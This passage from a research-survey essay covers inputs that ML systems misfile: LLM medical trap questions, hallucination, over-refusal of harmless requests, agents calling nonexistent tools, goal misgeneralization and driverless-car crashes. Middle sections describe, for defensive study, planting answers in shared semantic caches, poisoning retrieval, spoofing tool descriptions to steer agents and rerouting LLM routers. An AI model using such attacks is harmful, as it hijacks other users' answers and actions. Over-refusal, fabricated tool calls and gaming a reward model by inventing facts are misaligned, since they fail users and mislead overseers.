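Bedi and colleagues argue that a model which truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medical facts have not changed. This standard is too strict, since the new version also requires a different kind of judgment. For example, if a patient needs only reassurance and that option is listed alongside tests and drugs, the model only has to recognize it as the best one. When reassurance is removed from the list, the model must decide that every test and drug is unsuitable. Ranking the options is not enough for this, just as a classifier's ranking of its labels does not show whether any of them fits. Bedi and colleagues did not test people, so their results don't show how much the change would lower a doctor's score.

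*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tested both language models and people on 100 multiple-choice questions written for the study. In each question, a familiar clue suggests a familiar response, but another detail rules it out. In one, a patient who takes blood thinners is unusually drowsy, which would normally suggest bleeding in the brain, but the patient was born without a brain, so a brain scan for bleeding is pointless. Another question concerns an unreliable blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. The model o1 recommended measuring the pressure again on the forehead, using a special cuff that does not exist.

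To exclude questions that depended on specialist knowledge, Kim and colleagues kept only those that at least two of three physicians considered reasonable for a medical school graduate. Five other physicians averaged 66% on the test. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and o1 scored 48%. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the five physicians chose a wrong answer.

Newer models did much better. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) gave the same questions to models including Claude 4.1 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%, and none of these three models differed statistically significantly from the physicians. However, the comparison included only five physicians, whose average has a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 75%, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

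Shidara and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians had missed. In 15 attempts at each question, Claude 4.1 Opus was reliably right on 55% of them and reliably wrong on 25%, with mixed results on the rest. So the model and the physicians didn't always miss the same questions.

This is good evidence that language models do not inevitably give the familiar answer. It is weaker evidence about how they improved, because Kim and colleagues had put the questions online and newer models might have been trained on some of them. The models compared also date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores cannot establish how often the models released in 2026 make such mistakes.

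The effect of long reasoning is less clear. It made no difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on altered puzzles. But the two reasoning models that Bedi and colleagues tested lost less accuracy than the other four, and Shidara and colleagues found that reasoning models did better than others on the trap questions. Reasoning may help only once a model is good enough at it to detect the conflicting detail, but this is a guess because the studies used different problems.

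### Sentence patterns that stand in for subjects

In all these tests, the altered problem shares its subject and most of its words with the original. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied a less obvious resemblance, in grammar. They describe a sentence by its sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. If most questions with one such pattern in a model's training data are about geography, the model may come to treat the pattern itself as a sign of geography. In one example, a model correctly answered "France" when asked where Paris is located. It also answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning.

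To test this under controlled conditions, Shaib and colleagues used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data are public. They trained the models further (*fine-tuning*) on 21,606 statements that linked pairs of names, such as a place and its country. Each subject had its own sentence pattern, with neutral wording so that only the grammar revealed the subject. They then asked the models to complete the same kinds of pairs in various sentences. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

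| Change to the sentence | Subject's own pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 40% |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Key words replaced by opposites | 93% | 56% |
| Words replaced at random | 13% | 24% |
| Same meaning, different structure | 84% | 50% |

The results fit a model that uses grammar to help it identify the topic. They don't fit well with simple memorization of the pairs, because changing the sentence pattern should then have made little difference. Nor do they fit well with reliance on meaning, since replacing words with their opposites should then have lowered accuracy. However, accuracy was low when random words made the sentence meaningless, so the example about Paris is more extreme than the typical result.

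The evidence from models that Shaib and colleagues did not train is weaker. When GPT-4o had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, following instructions reworded with synonyms, its accuracy was 69% with familiar patterns and 36% with unfamiliar ones. But Shaib and colleagues did not know which patterns GPT-4o had seen in training, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording and as unfamiliar if it had not. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with a close synonym too, so this method can produce a gap even if familiarity has no effect. They call their results for GPT-4o speculative, and they did not test reasoning models.

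Their work also suggests that a model's safety training may not cover every form in which a request can arrive.

### Questions the model cannot answer

Some unfamiliar questions don't resemble famous ones. For example, a model trained on almost no text about a minor poet may still produce a birthplace and a list of books. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) investigates where such answers come from.

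Kang and colleagues observe that fine-tuning examples often contain facts the model does not already know. The model struggles to learn the right answer to each of these questions, but it can still reduce its errors by learning which answers tend to go with unfamiliar questions. The researchers call such an answer a "blind guess" because it does not depend on the particular question. They predicted that the model would later answer unfamiliar questions with the same guess.

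To test the prediction, they fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. For one copy, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. For another, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. Both copies tended to choose the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's answers moved toward an even split among the four letters, while the second's moved toward an even split between B and C.

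The same method can teach a model to answer "I don't know" when a question is unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on trivia questions, with "I don't know" as the answer to every unfamiliar one. This copy gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. They trained another copy on just as many "I don't know" answers, but assigned them to questions at random. That copy gave the answer about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. The difference therefore came from which questions had that answer in training, not from how often it appeared.

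Rewards can have a similar effect, as they did for the image classifier that learned to abstain. In another experiment, a language model earned 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. It learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when it also lost 3 points for abstaining, and to abstain on them when it lost nothing for doing so. Under the second rule, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

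This behavior resembles the drift toward a constant answer in image classifiers, but here the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples determine the constant. The model makes the same blind guess whatever the question resembles, unlike a model that gives the old solution to an altered puzzle because the puzzle resembles one particular problem. A nearest-category rule therefore describes only some of the ways language models handle unfamiliar inputs.

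Another model can also exploit the blind guess. Developers often train a language model using scores from a *reward model*, which estimates how good each answer is. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were factually correct. If all the unfamiliar examples in training had been correct, the reward model tended to rate any unfamiliar claim as correct. A language model trained on its scores could get high scores by inventing obscure facts. Language models trained with reward models that avoided overrating unfamiliar claims wrote more factual biographies and plot summaries.

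### Declining to answer

RoR-Bench includes 32 text problems that have no solution, such as one that asks which way the smoke from an electric locomotive will blow. No model in the main comparison recognized more than 14% of these as unsolvable, and DeepSeek-R1 recognized only 3%. When Yan and colleagues added the instruction to read literally and an example of another unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5's score rose from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1's rose only to 11%. Much of the difficulty, at least for GPT-4.5, was in considering that a problem might have no solution.

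*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention more broadly, with 20 models and 20 sets of questions. Some questions had unknown answers, some left out necessary information, and others relied on false assumptions or outdated facts. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. It did so even in mathematics and science, the main subjects of that fine-tuning.

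This seems to conflict with the results on the medical trap questions, where the strongest reasoning models often indicated that more information was needed. However, 53 of those 100 questions listed a request for more information among the options, so a model only had to choose it. An open question requires a model to generate that response without being given it. The models tested on the medical questions were also newer, which may explain part of the difference.

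*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to abstain when it can't. If so, developers may be able to improve abstention by training models to use this information.

### Refusing harmless requests

Models can also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is called *over-refusal*. A programmer who asks how to kill a process wants to stop a program, but a model that relied only on the word "kill" might mistake the question for a request to help with violence and refuse.

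Shaib and colleagues describe as benign a request for advice on how to "bomb an interview" (do very badly in one). In OLMo 2's fine-tuning data, the correct response to this request is a refusal, and the model also refused reworded versions. The model may not have confused the request with a harmful one by itself, since its training examples had already put the two in the same category.

When harmful requests are rare, most refusals can be mistaken even if the model refuses only a small share of harmless requests, just as most of the envelopes that the sorting office's detector rejected were familiar. A test of only harmful requests would not reveal these mistakes, but a test that paired each one with a similarly worded harmless request would. This second test would be an altered-problem test in which the changed detail makes refusal the wrong answer.

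## Agents and software that pick the closest stored option

The software around a language model often has a fixed list of labels, though the model itself does not. A bank's chatbot matches each message to one of the tasks it supports. A *semantic cache* stores old questions with their answers and, when a new question is similar enough, reuses an answer instead of running the model. Search programs choose documents for the model to read, and *routers* choose which of several models will answer. An *agent*, a model that acts through other software, chooses from a list of tools.

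Caches and search programs usually convert the request into an embedding and pick the stored item whose embedding is most similar. Many chatbots and routers instead use a trained classifier with one label per option. Agents with long tool lists may combine search with a language model. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) describes one such design, in which a search program retrieves the tools whose descriptions are most similar to the task and the language model then picks one of them.

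Suppose a railway's cache contains the question "When does the last train to Leeds leave on Friday?" with the answer 23:10. One passenger asks, "What time is Friday's final departure for Leeds?" Another asks, "When does the last train to Leeds leave on Saturday?", and the right answer is 21:40. If the stored question has the embedding (1, 0), the reworded question (0.92, 0.39) and the Saturday question (0.98, 0.20), then the cosine similarity to the stored question is 0.92 for the reworded question and 0.98 for the Saturday question. A cache that reuses answers above a threshold of 0.90 returns 23:10 to both passengers. Raising the threshold to 0.95 makes the results worse, because the cache then rejects the reworded question, which it could have answered correctly, and still gives the Saturday passenger a time that is 90 minutes too late.

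Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity Is Not Validity* that if a question that needs a different answer is at least as similar to a stored question as one that needs the same answer, no similarity threshold can reject the first and accept the second. In *vCache*, Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025) found that across 45,000 classification requests, similarity scores for correct and incorrect matches covered much the same range, and the best threshold varied greatly between stored requests.

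A cache also makes errors if it reuses an answer more often than the answer fits. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, express this as a lower bound:

share of reuses that are wrong ≥ 1 − (share of requests the answer fits) / (share of requests that receive it)

If 23:10 is the right answer for 3% of requests but the cache returns it for 4%, it is wrong for at least a quarter of the passengers who receive it.

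### Wrong answers in ordinary use

*MeanCache* (2024) tested 700 queries that had no duplicate in the cache, so any reused answer was a mistake. GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, reused answers for 233 of them, and the paper's design did so for 89. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) used 10,000 artificial requests that were similar in form but never repeated, and every answer that GPTCache reused was wrong. The paper's alternative generates a new response by following the pattern of earlier ones. On the simplest set of requests, it handled over 97%, and about 2% of its responses were wrong.

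Zhang, Yao and colleagues replayed 63,796 real prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, through a cache with a threshold of 0.90. Only 15.8% of the matches were between prompts that could share an answer. The figure was 14.2% for web searches and 53.3% for classification requests.

How strict a threshold of 0.90 is depends on the embedding model. Zhang, Yao and colleagues used a model called E5. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) compared search queries with toxic statements chosen without regard to the queries. The average similarity was 0.69 with an E5 model and 0.02 with another model, MiniLM. The low share of valid matches on LMArena is therefore partly a result of the threshold, and a carefully tuned cache could do better.

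Schroeder and colleagues' program, vCache, learns a separate threshold for each stored request. The operator chooses a maximum error rate, δ. If the program estimates that a stored answer is right with probability p, and p is below 1 − δ, it must ask the language model anyway with a probability of at least

((1 − δ) − p) / (1 − p)

With δ at 5% and p at 80%, this comes to 75%. The program reuses the answer in the other 25% of cases, and a fifth of those reuses are wrong, which is 5% of all cases. The program uses a cautious estimate of p because it has only a limited number of earlier requests to estimate it from.

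An answer counts as right here if it matches what the language model would have said, so the guarantee limits only the errors that matching adds, not the model's own. *Many Steps into One* (2026) reports a test of a similar cache in which 62% to 92% of reused answers were actually wrong, about the same as the error rate of the model that produced them.

### Requests that fit nothing on the list

A chatbot can also receive a request for something it can't do. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test of this, now known as CLINC150. Paid participants wrote 22,500 requests for 150 supported tasks and 1,200 requests that matched none of them. The unsupported requests were often close to supported ones. For example, the supported tasks included sending a text to one's mother but not creating a contact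 for her.

Larson and colleagues gave some classifiers an extra label for unsupported requests, with 100 or 250 training examples of it. Other classifiers rejected requests when their confidence was low. The table shows some of the results.

| Classifier and method | Supported requests classified correctly | Unsupported requests recognized |
|---|---|---|
| DialogFlow (Google's chatbot platform), extra label, 100 examples | 91.7% | 14.0% |
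| BERT (a pretrained language network), extra label, 100 examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT, low confidence | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| BERT, extra label, 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Rasa (an open-source chatbot toolkit), extra label, 250 examples | 90.9% | 66.0% |

Even the best system mistook a third of the unsupported requests for supported ones. All seven classifiers with an extra label for unsupported requests recognized more of them when the number of supported training examples was halved, without adding unsupported ones, though some improved only slightly. So how often a classifier answers "none of these" seems to depend partly on how common that answer was in its training data.

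The scores date from 2019, but researchers still use the test. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) uses it to evaluate a detector that learns boundaries around clusters of embeddings. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a study of how language models sort texts into groups, keeps the test set's 1,000 unsupported requests and counts "none" as their correct group. Two earlier studies of the same kind had dropped these requests, so a method wasn't penalized for always picking a group.

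Agents have a similar problem when none of their tools can do the job. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests models on this with 3,652 questions. In one example, a model can look up a student's records, but the user asks for the student's grades. For each question, the model can call a tool, ask for missing information, say that it can't help, or answer directly. A direct answer is always wrong, because every question needs current information, a database or some other tool.

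In 258 of the questions, the model had no tools. Ross and colleagues measured which of the four prewritten responses each model assigned the highest probability. That response was a call to a nonexistent tool in 67% of these questions for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 57% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The figure was 23% for the largest Qwen 2.5 model and 9% for the largest version of xLAM, a family trained specially for calling tools. GPT-4o and two related models, which wrote their own responses, called a tool 22% to 41% of the time, but their test included only 18 questions without tools.

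A model given an empty list of tools can't be choosing the closest one from that list. Ross and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a tool like one it saw in training, in which case the closest option comes from the training data. This explanation fits the Llama models best, since they generally called tools too readily. Qwen and xLAM often avoided calling a tool, but then made up an answer or asked for more information instead of saying they couldn't help.

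Training on similar questions reduced the problem. In a model with 4 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning cut the rate of calls to nonexistent tools from 16% to 4.3%, but accuracy fell from 57.9% to 51.7% on a separate test that required tool calls. It worked better to also show the model wrong responses to avoid. In a model with 8 billion parameters, this method cut the rate from 19% to 1.2% with no loss of accuracy on the other test. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how often current agents call unsuitable tools.

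### Planting an answer in a shared cache

The mistakes in the examples so far were accidental, but someone who can add an item to the store can try to make it the closest match for other people's requests.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this on caches that several users share. The attacker sends a malicious instruction together with extra text. A program adjusts the extra text until the embedding of the whole message is close to that of a question another user is likely to ask. The service stores its answer to this message in the cache. When the other user asks the question, the service returns the stored answer without running the language model.

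In a test with 50 ordinary questions and a collection of 4,185 malicious instructions, GPTCache returned the planted entry for 86.9% of the questions, and 81.1% of the questions received a response that showed the malicious behavior. Caching services from Amazon and Microsoft returned the planted entry 80.6% and 88.3% of the time, respectively. The attacker didn't need the cache's own embedding model. Text adjusted for one model matched in another between 50% and 87% of the time, compared with over 92% when the two models were the same.

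The consequences can be greater for an agent, because a stored response may contain an action. In one test, the attack reduced how often an agent chose the right tool from 93.2% to 8.7%. In a demonstration, a user asked a trading agent about market news, and the agent reused a planted response that ordered the sale of 5,000 shares.

Giving each user a separate cache prevents one user from planting answers for another, but the service can then reuse far fewer answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried a *salt*, a secret string that the cache adds to every question before computing the embedding. With the salt, the share of planted entries that the cache returned fell by at most 21 percentage points.

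Zhang, Yao and colleagues developed a check that deletes parts of the stored question and measures whether the rest is more similar to the new question. A planted question usually combines a rewording of the victim's question with extra text that produces the bad answer. Deleting the extra text might raise the similarity from 0.91 to 0.97, which is suspicious because deleting part of an honest paraphrase usually lowers its similarity. Deleting a harmless phrase such as "please answer briefly" can also raise the similarity, so the program rejects the match only if the deleted text also seems to have influenced the stored answer.

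They compared this check with other defenses, each adjusted to reject about 5% of valid matches. The table shows the share of planted entries that each defense blocked.

| Defense | Fluent question that steers the answer | Question with a wrong answer added | Instruction with machine-adjusted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher similarity threshold | 24.0% | 37.2% | 95.5% |
| Salt | 37.5% | 61.4% | 100% |
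| Language model that compares the questions | 72.3% | 69.5% | 100% |
| Deletion check | 82.0% | 95.6% | 98.2% |

The salt worked much better against machine-adjusted text here than in the earlier test, possibly because Zhang, Yao and colleagues also reset the similarity threshold. Using a language model to compare the questions takes 4.4 seconds per match, which cancels much of the benefit of a cache. The deletion check takes a small fraction of a millisecond.

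There is good evidence that the text helps because it contains information that the embeddings have lost. A classifier that used only the embeddings of the two questions blocked 61.5% of the fluent attacks, while one that used the results of the deletion check blocked 96.7%. Attackers who know about the check can adapt, but the strongest attempt succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 58.7% when the cache had no defense. The extra text has to be strong enough to change the answer, which makes it easier to detect.

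### Passages, tools and routers

Search programs have the same weakness if outsiders can add documents to the collection. Ben-Tov and Sharif planted passages in a collection of 8.8 million. Each planted passage began with a message the attacker wanted people to see. A program had adjusted the text after it to bring the passage's embedding close to the average embedding of many likely questions.

The average is a good target when the questions are closely related. For example, questions with the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) each have a similarity of 0.89 to their average. If the best genuine passage for each question scores 0.85, a single planted passage at the average outranks both genuine passages. With less related questions, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the similarity to the average is only 0.71, and the planted passage ranks below them.

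When Ben-Tov and Sharif aimed at a single known question, their passage came first in the results every time, for all nine embedding models. When they aimed at questions about one subject, such as Harry Potter, ten passages were enough to reach the top ten results for more than half of the questions on average with six of the nine models, though they had not used those questions to prepare the passages. When they aimed at questions on any subject, even 100 passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of the questions with most models.

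These tests assume the attacker has a copy of the embedding model, which is realistic for the many services that use public ones. Filtering out passages with unnatural wording stopped the basic attack, but versions adapted to read more naturally kept most of their success. A planted passage gives the attacker less control than a planted cache entry, because a language model still has to read the passage and write an answer.

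Tool descriptions are another kind of stored text that outsiders can write. *ToolTweak* (2025) notes that models choose tools mainly by their names, descriptions and lists of inputs, and presents an attack that changes this text to make an agent prefer one tool to another. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) considers an attacker who can't see the target agent, its instructions or its other tools. The attacker writes many versions of a likely request, tests descriptions on a different agent, and keeps those that both lead it to choose the malicious tool and read like ordinary descriptions. Once the target agent uses the tool, it generally sees only the message the tool returns, so the tool can do harm without the agent noticing.

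With a router, the attacker writes the request itself. Routers save money by sending difficult requests to a strong, expensive model and the rest to a weaker one. Suppose a request costs 10 cents on the strong model and 1 cent on the weak one, and the router normally sends 20% of requests to the strong model. An average request then costs 2.8 cents, but a customer whose requests all go to the strong model costs the service 10 cents per request.

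*Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) shows that an attacker can get almost any request sent to the strong model by adding the same piece of text to it, and that this also works on commercial routers. It suggests looking for users whose requests reach the strong model unusually often. *RerouteGuard* (2026) also considers attacks that send requests to a weaker model. These lower the quality of the answers, and a harmful request may get answered if it reaches a model with weaker safeguards.

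### How these attacks differ from exploiting rounded bets

The table compares these attacks with the exploitation of poker programs that round bets (hard translation).

| System | What the attacker supplies | What the system confuses | What the attacker can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker program | The input | Bets of different sizes | Chips |
| Router | The input | Easy and difficult requests | Use of a more expensive or less guarded model |
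| Semantic cache | A stored item | A planted question and an ordinary one | Control of another user's answer |
| Search program | A stored item | A planted passage and relevant ones | A place in the results |
| Tool list | A stored item | A malicious tool and an honest one | Hidden actions on the user's behalf |

The router is the closest parallel to poker. In the last three cases, the victim sends an ordinary request, and the attacker has changed which stored option is closest to it. This reverses the merging argument, because a poker opponent chooses the most profitable input against a fixed response, while someone who plants a cache entry chooses the response for a whole set of inputs.

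The boundary is also harder to find than the switching point between two bets, because an embedding has hundreds of dimensions. Attackers usually need a computer search and a copy of a similar model. Unlike poker winnings, an attack's success rate doesn't measure how much the attacker gains. A planted answer that the cache returns 87% of the time may be worth a lot or nothing, depending on who receives it and what they do with it.

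### The agent that ran past the coin

Some agents have no stored options and learn which actions to take by trial and error. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it 10 points. It trained on many different levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

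Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Counting collected coins can hide the failure, because the coin often lies on the agent's path. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent picks up the coin just by passing it, collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better simply because it was better at staying alive.

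One could call this a nearest-category error, because a level with its coin in the middle looks almost exactly like a training level, and the agent does what worked there. But the training levels also left the goal ambiguous, since reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward in all of them, just as the data in the fish example didn't favor either of the two networks.

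In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. Each object shares one feature with the original target, so either could count as the closest, and one could not have predicted the agent's choice from resemblance alone. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which shows that color mattered more to its choice than shape.

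When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in new levels. Both explanations predict this, since the added levels remove the ambiguity and also give the agent more similar cases to draw on. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level also collected it when it was elsewhere. An agent that copied its behavior from the most similar training level would presumably have kept running until it reached the last fifth. Ambiguous training is therefore the better explanation, although none of these experiments compared the agent's moves directly with those it made in the most similar training level.

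Even "run to the end" was only one of several goals that fit the training levels. The agent had two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated how many more points the agent would earn. The estimate was highest when the agent stood at the wall at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin did not change it significantly. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials. The part that chose actions had apparently learned to move right, while the other part had learned to assign a high value to the wall.

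These agents learned a single game from scratch. A language model already has information about what people usually want with coins, so the results can't show how often agents built on language models would make the same mistake. One way to alter an agent's environment is to take away all its tools. Ross and colleagues did this in some of their questions, and several models still tried to call a tool. Another way is to change the facts after the agent has stored an answer. *Many Steps into One* describes a cache that stored only verified answers, reused them only when a question was repeated exactly, and discarded them when notified of a change. It returned almost no outdated answers, but it could answer only 13% of queries in one step.

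## Records of driverless cars that misread what they met

A driverless car's software labels the objects around the car, predicts where each will go and plans a path that avoids them. After a serious crash, investigators sometimes publish the labels and predictions the car recorded. Unlike a test of a classifier, these records can show how a wrong label led to harm.

### A woman pushing a bicycle

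On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

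The software combined data from cameras, radar and *lidar*, which measures distance with laser pulses. It could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown, so it did not have a closed label set. It predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that label and from the positions where it had already detected the object. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of following the lane. An object labeled "other" had no goal, and the software assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

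| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
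| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly in its path |

An object that has moved 1.4 meters to the right in each of the last two seconds will probably move about as far in the next, whatever it is. But this prediction needs at least two positions, and after each change of label the software had only one, so it treated a woman who was walking across the road as stationary. Even when a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the goal the software assigned to vehicles and bicycles was to travel along the road, not across it.

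Even with the label "pedestrian", the software might not have predicted that the woman would cross the road. It assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk. It could use someone's measured speed to predict that they would cross elsewhere, but only if it kept labeling them as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalkers, and gave this as one reason the software never labeled the woman correctly.

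The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard and gave her a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision without decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown.

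A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that the car was about 22 meters away 1.2 seconds before impact and needed about 40 meters to stop within those limits. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it had about 50 meters left and needed about 42. If the software had predicted the woman's path correctly then, the car could probably have stopped in time, even though the software had labeled her as a bicycle.

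The NTSB named the human operator, rather than the labels, as the probable cause of the crash. She was distracted by her phone and looked up about a second before impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her less hard. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. The agency criticized how Uber assessed risks and supervised operators, and how Arizona oversaw testing. It also listed the woman's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, as a factor. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

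Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when the object's label changed. The company told investigators that the revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

### A front impact recorded as a side impact

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company that General Motors mostly owned. The taxi hit her, stopped for a moment, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and published a redacted version of the firm's analysis in the *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024).

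The taxi had correctly labeled the woman as a pedestrian before the other car hit her. As she tumbled over that car, the taxi's software labeled and tracked her only intermittently. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and stayed put.

After a collision, the taxi's software chose between responses that included an emergency stop and pulling over to the outermost lane. The choice depended partly on whether the impact was at the front, at the rear or on one side, which the software determined from where it had been tracking the object just before contact. The woman was lying on the road, and the lidar sensors used for this tracking could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

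The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map marked the edge of that lane wrongly, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. The taxi moved off again and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped when its left rear wheel rotated differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. The woman's legs were in the cameras' view throughout, but the software never labeled or tracked her after the impact.

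Exponent found that the car's intermittent labels for the woman did not contribute to the decision to pull over. The collision software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as if it were a person, but it was wrong about where she was. This still resembles a nearest-category error, because the software put an unusual collision into a familiar category and gave the response designed for it.

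Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the law firm behind the wider inquiry had Cruise and General Motors as clients. Exponent also worked for Cruise and relied on the company's data. However, Exponent's technical account is unflattering to Cruise, and it matches the defect that Cruise reported to regulators in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and reported that an update would have kept the taxi stationary after the collision.

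### Buses, floods and closed lanes

Software can also recognize an object and still misjudge the situation. In the United States, drivers must normally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In 2025, Waymo's driverless cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the software also had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, it wrongly classified some cars waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. Moving would have been right if the bus had been trying to get past, but these buses were stationary. Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. It reported 12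 traffic citations and no collisions.

Two recalls in 2026 had very different stated causes. In April, an empty Waymo car detected possibly impassable flood water, then drove into it at reduced speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software could slow for such water on faster roads without stopping. The error was therefore in the car's response to the hazard rather than in its labeling.

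In May, seven Waymo cars near San Francisco drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". That wording leaves open whether the cars misread the cones or recognized the closure and drove in anyway.

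### Traffic cones on the hood

In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel publicized how to disable driverless taxis by putting a traffic cone on the hood. A television crew filmed the result. According to SFist (2023), the cars stopped, flashed their lights and did not move until a technician arrived. Mission Local (2023) reported that the protesters stopped about 10 cars on their most successful night.

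This meets the conditions for exploiting a system because the protesters chose the input, could predict the response, and gained publicity before a state commission voted on whether to let Waymo and Cruise expand. The commission still approved the expansion. In a video quoted by Fortune (2023), the protesters told viewers that "anyone can do it". Some members of the group worked in technology, so those who developed the method may have had relevant knowledge, but copying it required none.

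It is not publicly known why the cone worked. Mission Local reported that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency. If so, the software may have responded to a cone on the car's hood as it would to one on the road, which would be a nearest-category error. A Waymo spokesperson called the protesters' understanding of the cars incorrect, but the article gives no other explanation from the company. The Car Guide's *Self-Driving Car Opponents Have a New Weapon* says, without citing evidence, that the cone blocked the roof sensors. Neither company answered questions about the cause, according to *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR that KQED republished.

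The cars may also have been following a rule to stop and wait for help if anything unexpected was on the vehicle. In that case the software would have misread nothing, and the protesters would have been exploiting a form of rejection. Testing other objects could help distinguish these explanations. If a plain box of the same size also stopped the cars, the software would not need to recognize a cone. If a small cone that blocked no sensors stopped them but a small box did not, the label would probably matter.

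### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

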